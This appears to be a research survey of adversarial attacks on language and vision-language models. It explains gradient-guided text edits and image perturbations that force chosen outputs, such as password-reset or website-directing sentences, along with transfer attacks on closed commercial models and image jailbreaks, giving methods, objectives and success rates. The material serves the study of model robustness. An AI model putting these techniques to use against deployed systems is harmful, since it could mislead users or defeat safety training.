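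These examples worked only as audio files and lost their effect when played through a speaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner left open whether the examples would transfer to other recognisers.

### Why text is the hard case

An attacker can change every number in an image or sound input by a tiny amount, but the smallest possible edit to text replaces, adds or removes one character. A reader can see that edit unless it swaps characters that look alike on screen. Changing a word can also change the meaning, in which case the model ought to change its answer.

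Gradients still help, but they only suggest which edits to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that character. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, and the estimated change in the loss J is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

If the gradient of the loss is 1.5 at the entry for "P" and −0.5 at the entry for "d", replacing "d" with "P" should raise the loss by about 2. One gradient gives an estimate for every possible swap. These estimates are approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a character can only be replaced whole. The attack therefore has to make the swap, run the model again and compute a new gradient before choosing the next swap.

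HotFlip fooled a network that sorted news stories into four topics. Changing one letter in "mood" made the network reclassify a story about a South African township from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the network misclassify more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% on the altered text.

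Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and allowed a swap only if the new word was the same part of speech and close in meaning. With one or two swaps, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had got right. Some of these mistakes are quite natural. For instance, replacing "nice" with "wonderful" in a scathing review made the classifier label it positive.

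Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence to each paragraph rather than trying to preserve the text. To write the sentence, a program replaced some of the words in the question, invented an answer to the altered question and combined the two into a statement, which online workers then corrected. If the question asks where Tesla moved in 1880, the added sentence might name the city that someone else moved to in 1881. The addition doesn't change the correct answer to the original question.

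Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. For each paragraph, this attack tried up to five sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most. A sentence picked at random, without querying any system, still reduced the average to about 47%. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 89.2% with the randomly picked sentences.

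Jia and Liang describe the reading systems as "overstable", meaning that they treat two sentences with different meanings as the same because the words are similar. They contrast this with the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which treat two pictures that look the same as different. The single random sentence worked on all sixteen systems, which is a form of transfer, but the attack was based on a person's guess about how such systems go wrong, not on a surrogate's gradients.

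Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a textual counterpart to universal perturbations, using gradients to choose the words of a short phrase, or trigger, that has the same effect on any input it is attached to. In a test where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does. The researchers report that triggers built on one model transferred to others on every task they tried.

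Such triggers are easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that triggers of several words tend to read as nonsense because the search updates each word separately. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimised text can also transfer between chat models, but Meade and colleagues found in 2024 that this transfer was inconsistent.

### Inside a vision-language model

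Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector. A projection converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens. The language model processes them with the user's question and writes an answer.

Many of these models take their encoder from CLIP, a system trained to give images and their captions similar embeddings. LLaVA, for example, connects a CLIP encoder to a language model through a single linear layer. OpenFlamingo also uses CLIP but adds layers to the language model that use information from the image during text generation.

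*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) gives the dimensions of a more recent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its encoder has 32 layers and divides the image into 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The projection merges each block of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 visual tokens of 3,584 numbers each. The language model has 28 layers and generates text from a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

An attacker can make finer changes to an image input than to a text input. For each token of text, the language model looks up a vector in a table, so an attacker who types can only pick from the 152,064 vectors in that table. A visual token can be any vector the encoder and projection can produce, and it changes slightly when a pixel does. Every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the output tokens is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient to work out how a small change in each pixel would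 affect the loss for a whole sentence, and run projected gradient descent as they would on a classifier.

An image of 1,024 such patches has 602,112 pixel values to adjust. These values change in steps of 1/255, which are small enough for gradients to be a good guide.

### Forcing an answer

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, applied this to OpenFlamingo with very small budgets. Their untargeted attack raised the loss for a correct caption. They measured the damage with CIDEr, which compares a caption's phrases with those in human-written captions and gives more weight to unusual ones. Scores start at 0, and a good system can exceed 100. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on clean photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. The attack reduced this to 9.6 with an L∞ budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 with 4/255. Human captions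 shuffled at random among the photographs scored about 3.

The examples in the paper leave little doubt that the captions were wrong, which a low CIDEr score alone does not prove. At 1/255, the model described a herd of horses in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. At 4/255, some outputs were not descriptions at all, such as "spider web" repeated over and over.

For the targeted attack, they counted a success if the target sentence appeared anywhere in the output. They ran 500 steps per image.

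| Target sentence | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Four words, asking the reader to reset a password | 51.7% | 100% |
| Eight words, a false health claim | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The success rates at 1/255 were low partly because the attack ran for so few steps. In a separate test on 100 images with this budget, the targeted attack succeeded 12% of the time after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. The untargeted attack worked much faster, bringing the CIDEr score below 39 in ten steps. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 steps in their main experiments because more would have taken too much compute, so those results probably understate how vulnerable the model was.

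In these tests, the attacker also knew the exact text that would accompany the image, but someone who posts a perturbed picture online cannot know what a user will ask about it. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) therefore summed the loss over many instructions, drawn from a set of 52,000, and tested the resulting image on 1,000 others. They tried to make a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model output a fixed sentence directing the user to a website. An attack succeeded only if the output matched that sentence exactly.

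| Limit on the change | Exact matches on new instructions |
|---|---|
| L∞, 1/255 or 2/255 | 0% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 94% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 99% |
| Fixed square covering 7% of the image | 95% |
| Square covering 51% of the image, placed at random | 98% |

The sharp change between 2/255 and 4/255 is hard to compare with the 51.7% that Schlarmann and Hein achieved at 1/255, because Bailey and colleagues used a different model and a stricter test in which a single image had to work with every instruction.

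The same method can work when the target output depends on the user's message. In one experiment, the model had to copy that message into a fixed template. The attack succeeded 73% to 96% of the time with perturbation limits between 4/255 and 32/255, and never at 2/255.

*Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes the same goal for newer attacks, in which one perturbed image should make a model give the same response whatever the user asks.

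### Images against text

Bailey and colleagues also tried to make the model output the website sentence using text alone. They used a leading gradient-guided search to find 32 tokens to append to every instruction. The output exactly matched the target 13.5% of the time, compared with 94% for an image with a budget of 4/255.

Much of this gap comes from how success was judged. Most of the text attack's outputs contained the target sentence but then added a few more tokens. These would have counted as successes under the test that Schlarmann and Hein used, which only requires the target to appear somewhere in the output. But the text attack failed outright on the harder target, which included the user's message, with a success rate of 0%.

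*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether text attacks do worse because language models resist them or because the search methods are poor. The test used GPT-2, a small language model that takes little compute to run, and phrases that almost always have the same continuation, as "Barack" is followed by "Obama". By trying huge numbers of preceding texts, the researchers found rare ones that made the model continue differently. They then tested whether two gradient-guided searches could find text that produced the same unusual continuation. Every task was already known to have at least one solution, so a failure would point to a weakness in the search.

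The better search solved 11.1% of the tasks, and the other solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. A failed text attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. The tests used only GPT-2 and the searches available in 2023, so they don't show how well a newer search would do.

On models trained to avoid offensive language, perturbed images always produced the text the researchers had chosen, while text searches did so at most 8% of the time. The image attacks started from random noise and had no tight limit on the size of the perturbation, so they show that a working perturbation is easy to find, but not that it is imperceptible. Carlini and colleagues reported that the perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable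 than the others, but these averages differ by a factor of only three to five.

The success of image attacks shows that some sequences of input vectors make the language model write the chosen words, since the visual tokens enter it alongside the text. Carlini and colleagues conjecture that a good enough search method could find sequences of real words that do the same.

### Two objectives

The attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo all fit the output text. If q is the user's question and ŷ is the target answer, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

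minimise −Σ log p(ŷₗ | ŷ₁, …, ŷₗ₋₁, q, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This requires gradients through the entire model. An attacker can instead ignore the language model and work on the encoder alone. If E(x) is the embedding that the encoder gives an image, the attacker picks a second image x_t that shows what they want the model to see, and solves

maximise cos(E(x + δ), E(x_t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

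where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The language model then receives nearly the same information as it would from x_t, and describes that image instead.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) takes this approach and gives the example of a military tank that a model describes as an ambulance. The attacker needs full access to the encoder but not to the language model, so the attack takes less computation. Since many products start from the same few public encoders, an image designed to fool one encoder could work on any system that contains that encoder.

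| | Fitting the output text | Matching an embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients needed | Through the whole model | Through the image encoder |
| What the attacker chooses | The words of the answer | What the image seems to show |
| New questions | The attacker has to optimise over many questions | The model answers each one as if it had the other image |
| Usual test of success | Whether the target text appears | Whether the answer describes the target |

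Matching an embedding does not guarantee the intended answer. *Corrupted but Correct* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The first stage of its attack ran for 500 steps on the encoder alone, pulling each image's representation towards a target concept. This stage brought the loss below a set threshold for 47 of 200 images. The model's answer included the target word for 38 of these images but not for the other nine.

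The remaining 153 images never reached the threshold. The attack succeeded much less often than those in the 2023 experiments, but this may not mean that newer models are more robust. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, and Schlarmann and Hein's results show that a targeted attack can gain a lot from running for more than 500 steps.

An attacker cannot always put an instruction into an image by matching embeddings. Bailey and colleagues wanted an image that would act like a typed prompt stating that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They tried to give the image an embedding close to the prompt's, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done, but could not get close enough to affect the answers. Image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions, which researchers call the modality gap.

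They succeeded by fitting the image to the model's output instead. For each of many unrelated instructions, they recorded the model's next-token probabilities with the prompt present, then trained the image to produce the same probabilities without it. On 20 questions about the tower, such as which river runs beside it, 85% of the answers were consistent with Rome when changes to the image were unlimited. The figure fell to 40% with a limit of 32/255 and 10% with a limit of 16/255. Making the model answer as if a false fact were true thus took far larger perturbations than making it repeat a fixed sentence.

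Bailey and colleagues describe this as the difference between hiding instructions in an image and changing the data it contains. They point out that all the perturbed images known to work on models the attackers could not inspect had changed the data, by altering embeddings. They also report that their own images did not work on a model they were not built for.

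## Perturbed images that closed multimodal models misdescribe

An attacker can target a commercial vision-language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, without being able to inspect it. The attacker alters a photograph until several public image encoders give it nearly the same embedding as a different image, then asks the commercial model to describe the altered photograph. When the attack works, the model describes the other image instead of the one a person sees. Since 2025, researchers have reported success rates above 90% on some commercial models, though these rates depend heavily on how they define success.

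### Embeddings in place of labels

Suppose the attacker has m public encoders E₁, …, Eₘ, a source image x and a target image xₜ. The basic attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise (1/m) Σ cos(Eₖ(x + δ), Eₖ(xₜ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is the embedding-matching objective from the previous section, averaged over several encoders, most of them versions of CLIP. The usual budget is 16/255.

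Most of the method comes from attacks on classifiers. Liu and colleagues showed in 2016 that targeted examples transfer far more often when the attacker builds them on several networks at once. Researchers added momentum in 2017 and random resizing in 2018 to improve transfer, and the newer attacks use momentum and random crops for the same purpose.

The main change is that the attacker targets an image's embedding instead of a label. Liu and colleagues had to choose labels from ImageNet's list, although Clarifai, the commercial service they attacked, used a different one. With embeddings, the attacker can target any photograph without needing a list of labels or knowing how the closed model phrases its answers. The drawback is that success becomes a matter of degree, because a description can match the target image in some details and miss others.

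### From Bard to GPT-4.5

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackVLM, which Yunqing Zhao and others published in 2023, as the first targeted transfer attack on these models. Yunqing Zhao's team found that matching a target image's embedding worked better than matching a target text's, which fits the modality gap described earlier.

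Later in 2023, several of the researchers behind the momentum attack tested Google's chatbot Bard. Li and colleagues report that the perturbed images misled Bard 22% of the time and that Bard refused to answer another 5%. The Bard study counted an attack as successful when Bard misidentified the main object in the image, so its rate is not directly comparable with those from later studies.

Li and colleagues then introduced M-Attack, which matches random parts of the photograph and the target image instead of the whole images. They built it on three CLIP encoders and tested it on 100 photographs with a budget of 16/255. A language model scored, from 0 to 1, how similar the closed model's description of the altered photograph was to its description of the target image, and they counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They also labelled each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid,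 eating, cake", and counted how many the description matched.

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The paper's subtitle states a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which the first column supports. In the same tests, AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time. The attack that had worked on Bard reached 9% on GPT-4o, and AnyAttack, the best of the earlier methods, reached 42%. M-Attack was a large improvement, but it still failed on most images with the two Claude models.

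With a perturbation budget of 8/255, M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. Halving the budget to 4/255 reduced the rates to 26%, 11% and 1%.

### Why matching parts of the image helped

Li and colleagues first examined why earlier attacks failed. The failed perturbations resembled uniform noise, with no visible trace of the target, and the models often responded with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". They put the share of vague responses at around 20%, but their figures range from 6% to 76%, with the highest rates on Gemini.

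At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered photograph, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of the target image or a crop of the target. Successive crops differ but overlap. Over hundreds of steps, faint shapes from the target build up in the perturbation, especially near the centre, where most crops overlap.

The researchers compared this with matching the whole photograph to the whole target. Whole-image matching brought the two embeddings closest together on the surrogate encoders but succeeded least often against the closed models. This looks like the overfitting that makes many-step attacks on classifiers transfer badly. Random crops may reduce this overfitting, as random resizing does.

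Cropping the altered photograph was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Random rotations and shifts also change which part of the image the encoder receives. They worked fairly well in place of crops, but random colour changes did not. Using one encoder instead of three lowered success by about 40%.

Li and colleagues argue that local matching works because it gives the perturbation clear, meaningful detail. The shapes visible in the perturbation support this, but the results would be similar if crops helped only by preventing overfitting. The two explanations are compatible, since different encoders are likely to respond similarly to a recognisable shape.

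### Gradients that changed direction at every step

Some of the same researchers later found that M-Attack was inefficient. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from consecutive steps in the region where the two crops overlapped. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was close to zero, so each step pushed the shared pixels in a direction almost unrelated to the one before. The researchers had expected similar gradients because the crops had many pixels in common.

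Part of the cause is that vision transformers, which CLIP encoders usually use, cut an image into a fixed grid of patches. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, and so changes how the network relates the patches to one another. The gradient is also concentrated in sharp spikes, so a similar pattern shifted by a few pixels barely overlaps with the original. When the target was fixed and only the source crop varied, the cosine similarity between their gradients fell below 0.1 once two crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. ResNet-50, an older network without a patch grid, gave much more consistent gradients.

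Cropping the target image adds a different problem, because it changes the embedding the attack aims for. One step might aim for a dog's head and the next for the grass beside it.

Zhao and colleagues address both problems in M-Attack-V2. At each step, the attack averages the gradients from several crops of the source image. It also crops the target only slightly and adds a few images with similar embeddings as extra targets, so the targets vary somewhat but stay close to the intended subject.

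Averaging over crops, like averaging over networks, helps because the shared parts of the gradients add up while the unrelated parts largely cancel. For example, if the gradients of any two crops have a cosine of 0.02, the averages of two separate sets of ten have a cosine of about 0.17. In the paper's measurements, the cosine between steps rose from nearly zero with M-Attack to about 0.2 with M-Attack-V2, though steadier targets also contributed.

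Because M-Attack's gradients were nearly perpendicular, most of each step was wasted, but the attack still worked because small shared components can add up over hundreds of steps. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, though this comparison favors M-Attack-V2 because each of its steps uses several crops and so needs more computation. In a fairer test, a reduced version of M-Attack-V2 that took only 9% longer per image than M-Attack still raised the success rate by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 points on GPT-4o.

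### Results on the models of 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on six recent commercial models, again with a budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.3. They first used 100 pairs of source and target images, then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs for every model except Claude. At the 16/255 budget, people who knew that some images were perturbed picked out 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images.

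| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The larger test is more reliable, and it confirms that M-Attack-V2 is the stronger attack. Most rates were lower than on the first 100 pairs, by 7 to 15 points for M-Attack-V2 on the GPT-6 models and Gemini.

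The individual percentages are less stable than the table suggests. With what appear to be the same settings and the same number of pairs, another table in the paper lists M-Attack-V2's success rate as 68% instead of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58% instead of 76% on GPT-6 Luna. In the tests of separate components, removing the averaging over crops lowered success by 11 points on Astra and 14 on Luna. This is weak evidence about the averaging, because the two tables already differ by 8 points on Astra and 18 on Luna. Removing both the averaging and the extra targets lowered success by 19 and 26 points, which is more convincing.

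Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, take a different approach to local detail. A transformer encoder produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches the whole-image vectors as usual. It also groups the patch vectors of each image into a small number of clusters and minimises

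Σ Pᵢⱼ(1 − Sᵢⱼ),

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine between cluster i of the altered photograph and cluster j of the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that the attack gives to matching them. An earlier version, FOA-Attack, required every cluster to be matched in full. If the photograph has a large sky and the target is a kitchen, the sky then has to match some part of the kitchen, and any resemblance is likely to be a quirk of the surrogate. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for clusters that have no good match.

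The attack also computes gradients for copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. On 100 pairs and six commercial models, the full method had an average success rate of 85.5%. This fell to 69.2% without local matching and 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes. Li and colleagues had found that colour changes did little when used in place of crops, but this attack uses them in addition to matching local detail.

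In the main tests, Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. They compared IAU-FOA with M-Attack-V2 and with MPCAttack, which adds other kinds of encoders to the CLIP models. All three attacks used the same five surrogates. The table omits two of the eleven commercial models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
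|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

In August 2026, the researchers tested the five newest models: the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on these five, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack and 41.7% for M-Attack-V2.

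In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) present VISTA, an attack that uses a model's answers to decide where to perturb an image. It hides parts of the photograph, asks a vision-language model about each version, and concentrates the perturbation where hiding something changed the answers most. Its highest success rate across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93% when an open model answered these questions and 97% when the closed model itself did. These maximums are not comparable with averages such as 66.7%.

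### What counts as a success

Nearly all of these rates depend on a similarity threshold. Suppose ten descriptions receive scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. The success rate is 80% with a threshold of 0.3, 50% with 0.5 and 10% with 0.9, even though the closed model's answers are the same.

Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.3, while Jia and colleagues used 0.5. A score just above 0.3 may mean only that the two descriptions share a setting or a minor object. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 95% of the time by similarity, but only 13% of the descriptions matched every keyword. For M-Attack-V2, the similarity and keyword rates were 97% and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 60% and 20% on GPT-6 Astra.

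Average scores give some idea of what a stricter threshold would do. On the five newest models tested by Jia and colleagues, IAU-FOA's average similarity was 0.542, and 66.7% of descriptions scored at least 0.5. At most 52% can have scored 0.9 or more, because a larger share would have raised the average. The true figure could be much lower. Two older attacks, AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, had average success rates below 1% on six commercial models even at a threshold of 0.5, so their rates at 0.9 would be practically zero.

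The keyword measure can also overstate an attack's success, because unrelated photographs can share a common keyword. In the 2026 tests by Zhao and colleagues, AttackVLM hardly ever succeeded by the similarity measure, yet 11% to 18% of descriptions matched at least a quarter of the target's keywords. An attack with no effect would probably get a rate in this range.

Both measures also rely on a language model's judgement. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the newer models, including itself. They had used GPT-4o to judge the older models, so a change in scores between the two groups may partly reflect the change of judge. The judge compares each description only with the target, so a model that mentions the target's subject can count as fooled even if it also describes the real contents of the photograph, as in the earlier example where GPT-5 mentioned an overlaid horse.

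The choice of images also affects the success rate. Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on the same six commercial models, using first 100 and then 1,000 pairs. The average success rate of their new attack, IAU-FOA, was 85.5% on the 100 pairs and 75.0% on the 1,000. The two older attacks also dropped by about 10 points, so the 100 pairs were probably easier than average.

### Who runs the comparison

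In each of these papers, the researchers who designed the new attack also tested the older ones it beat, and results for the same older attack can differ widely between papers. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 19% to 49% for AnyAttack on their six commercial models, while Jia and colleagues report less than 1% on each of theirs. The different thresholds, 0.3 and 0.5, cannot explain this gap. AnyAttack's average similarity in Jia and colleagues' tests was at most 0.032 on any model, so at most 11% of descriptions could have reached 0.3. The two groups attacked different models, and Jia and colleagues also replaced the surrogates used by most of the older methods with their own five, which may have weakened AnyAttack.

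The two papers also differ on which of two recent attacks is better. With the same five surrogates, Zhao and colleagues found that their M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. Jia and colleagues, who developed neither attack, found the two within a point of each other on every GPT-5 model they tested, and MPCAttack well ahead on Gemini. Different target models and thresholds may account for some of the disagreement.

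Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) present FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The method matches fine detail in the patch vectors and smooths the gradient before each step. They tested it on 15 models with 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. Its largest reported gains over M-Attack-V2 were on Anthropic's models, at 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran M-Attack-V2 without its extra target images, so that every attack had only one target image. That rule is reasonable, but it removes one of the two main parts of M-Attack-V2, which may account for some of the improvement.

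Researchers also choose settings for their attacks by testing them on closed models. Jia and colleagues set three parameters of IAU-FOA to the values that worked best on the six commercial models in their main comparison. An attacker who sends no queries before the final image could not tune the parameters this way. The five models tested in August were not used to choose these values, so their 66.7% average better indicates how the attack performs on an unfamiliar model than the 75.0% average on the original six.

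### Are newer models harder to fool?

Headline rates from different years are not comparable, because the attacks, thresholds, judges and images all changed. The tests by Jia and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they varied only the closed model.

All three attacks in the table succeeded less often on the GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. IAU-FOA's success rate was 67% to 70% on the two older models and 56% to 61% on the three newer ones. Success rates were also 4 to 7 percentage points lower on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8. But every attack did 3 to 4 points better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer models were not more resistant at every company.

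M-Attack's results over a longer period show an even larger contrast. Its success rate on OpenAI's models was 95% for GPT-4o, 98% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models, it rose from 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge changed between the older and newer models, but a stricter judge should have lowered the rates for both companies. The models themselves must therefore have changed, with OpenAI's becoming less vulnerable to the attack and Anthropic's more vulnerable.

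Longer reasoning appears to give models little protection. M-Attack did almost as well on o1, a reasoning model, as on GPT-4o, and its success rate on GPT-5 fell only from 98% at the lowest reasoning setting to 93% at the highest. M-Attack-V2 fooled o3 98% of the time, even though o3 can zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, o3 flagged the centre of a picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but still gave an answer close to the target. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens only in text, after the image encoder has passed on misleading information.

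Some of the resistance comes from a poor match between the surrogates and the closed model. Zhao and colleagues tried four pairs of public encoders as surrogates, and the success rate ranged from 79% to 96% on GPT-4o but from 5% to 70% on Claude 3.7. The low rates on Claude in early 2025 were therefore partly due to the choice of encoders.

The same may be true of the GPT-6 models. Adding two encoders of other kinds to M-Attack-V2 raised its success rate from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. These models are harder to fool than GPT-5 was with the attacks of 2025, but using a wider range of surrogates removes part of that difference. The perturbation budget still limits even the stronger attacks. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at most 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though it fooled Grok 4.7 on 57% of images.

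## When perturbed images fail to transfer

Images perturbed to look like another picture to a model often mislead closed models, but images optimized to make one open model give a chosen reply mostly fail on other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), by Schaeffer and colleagues, reports that images made to get past one model's safety training rarely worked on another, across more than 40 vision-language models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Cui, Li and colleagues, claims much better transfer for such images.

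Both kinds of attack use gradients from public models to alter pixels, so it is not obvious why one transfers so much better than the other. The question is difficult partly because "transfer" can mean several things. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a street so that a model answers "unknown" when asked what it shows. The attack transfers across prompts if the model also answers "unknown" to a question about the cars. It transfers across images if the same perturbation works on a photograph of a kitchen, and across models if a different model also answers "unknown".

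### One image, many questions

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured transfer across prompts with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted a success only if the model's whole output was the target text, usually "unknown". On OpenFlamingo, a perturbation built with one prompt succeeded 22% of the time across the test prompts. Building it with ten prompts raised the rate to 62%, but using more did not raise it further, with 57% for 50 prompts and 60% for 100.

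Their own method, CroPA, makes the prompts harder during the attack. It adjusts the image to make the target text more likely while adjusting the prompt's embedding to make it less likely:

min over δ, max over η of loss(x + δ, q + η, t),

where x is the image, q is the prompt's embedding, t is the target text, and δ and η are the changes to the image and the prompt. The attacker then discards η and uses only the perturbed image. When the researchers converted the altered prompt embeddings back to the nearest words, they got the original prompts. CroPA had therefore prepared the image for inputs that nobody can type, which may be why it beat simply adding more prompts.

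| Type of prompt (OpenFlamingo) | Built with one prompt | Built with ten | Ten, with CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that suit any photograph | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Questions about this photograph | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Requests for a label | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Requests for a caption | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 62% | 74% |

An image that makes the model answer "unknown" to almost every question can still fail on most requests for a caption. Success also depends on the target text, in ways that are hard to predict. CroPA's average success rate was 87% for "metaphor" but 55% for "not sure", even though "not sure" is a much more natural response to a picture. Luo and colleagues found no link between the success rate and the target's length or meaning.

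Increasing the perturbation beyond 16/255 made little difference. CroPA's average rose from 45% at 8/255 to 74% at 16/255, but only to 75% at 32/255.

These rates are lower than the 94% that Bailey and colleagues achieved with a smaller budget, but they optimised over far more prompts and attacked a different model. An attacker who can inspect a model therefore seems able to achieve transfer across prompts with enough optimisation.

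### Other images and other models

When Luo and colleagues changed the photograph as well as the prompt, success fell to nearly zero. This is not surprising, because the attack had not optimised the perturbation to work on other photographs. Luo and colleagues suggest that searching over many images, as is done for universal perturbations, might help, but they did not try it.

Success was also close to zero between models with very different designs. A set reply did not transfer reliably even in the best case, between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar image encoders but, in this test, different language models. With ten prompts, CroPA images built on BLIP-2 succeeded 86% of the time on BLIP-2 itself but 8% of the time on InstructBLIP, and images built on InstructBLIP succeeded 6% of the time on BLIP-2.

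A similar encoder does seem to help, though. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which repeated and extended these experiments, found that targeted transfer was notably higher between models with similar encoders and varied drastically otherwise. It therefore compares transfer across models and images using untargeted attacks. This is a much easier test, because Luo and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the output differs from the one for the clean image.

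### Why attacks on one encoder carry over poorly

To affect another vision-language model, an attack on an encoder alone must change the output of that model's encoder, and the change must then carry through the projection and the language model and alter the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied both conditions in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, using untargeted attacks, which push an image's features away from their original values. An attack succeeded if a language model judged that the resulting caption no longer plausibly described the clean image.

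The table gives success rates on LLaVA for four surrogate encoders. LLaVA's own encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. VT-Attack is an earlier method, and GDA is the paper's new one.

| Surrogate encoder | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 28.4% | 34.2% |
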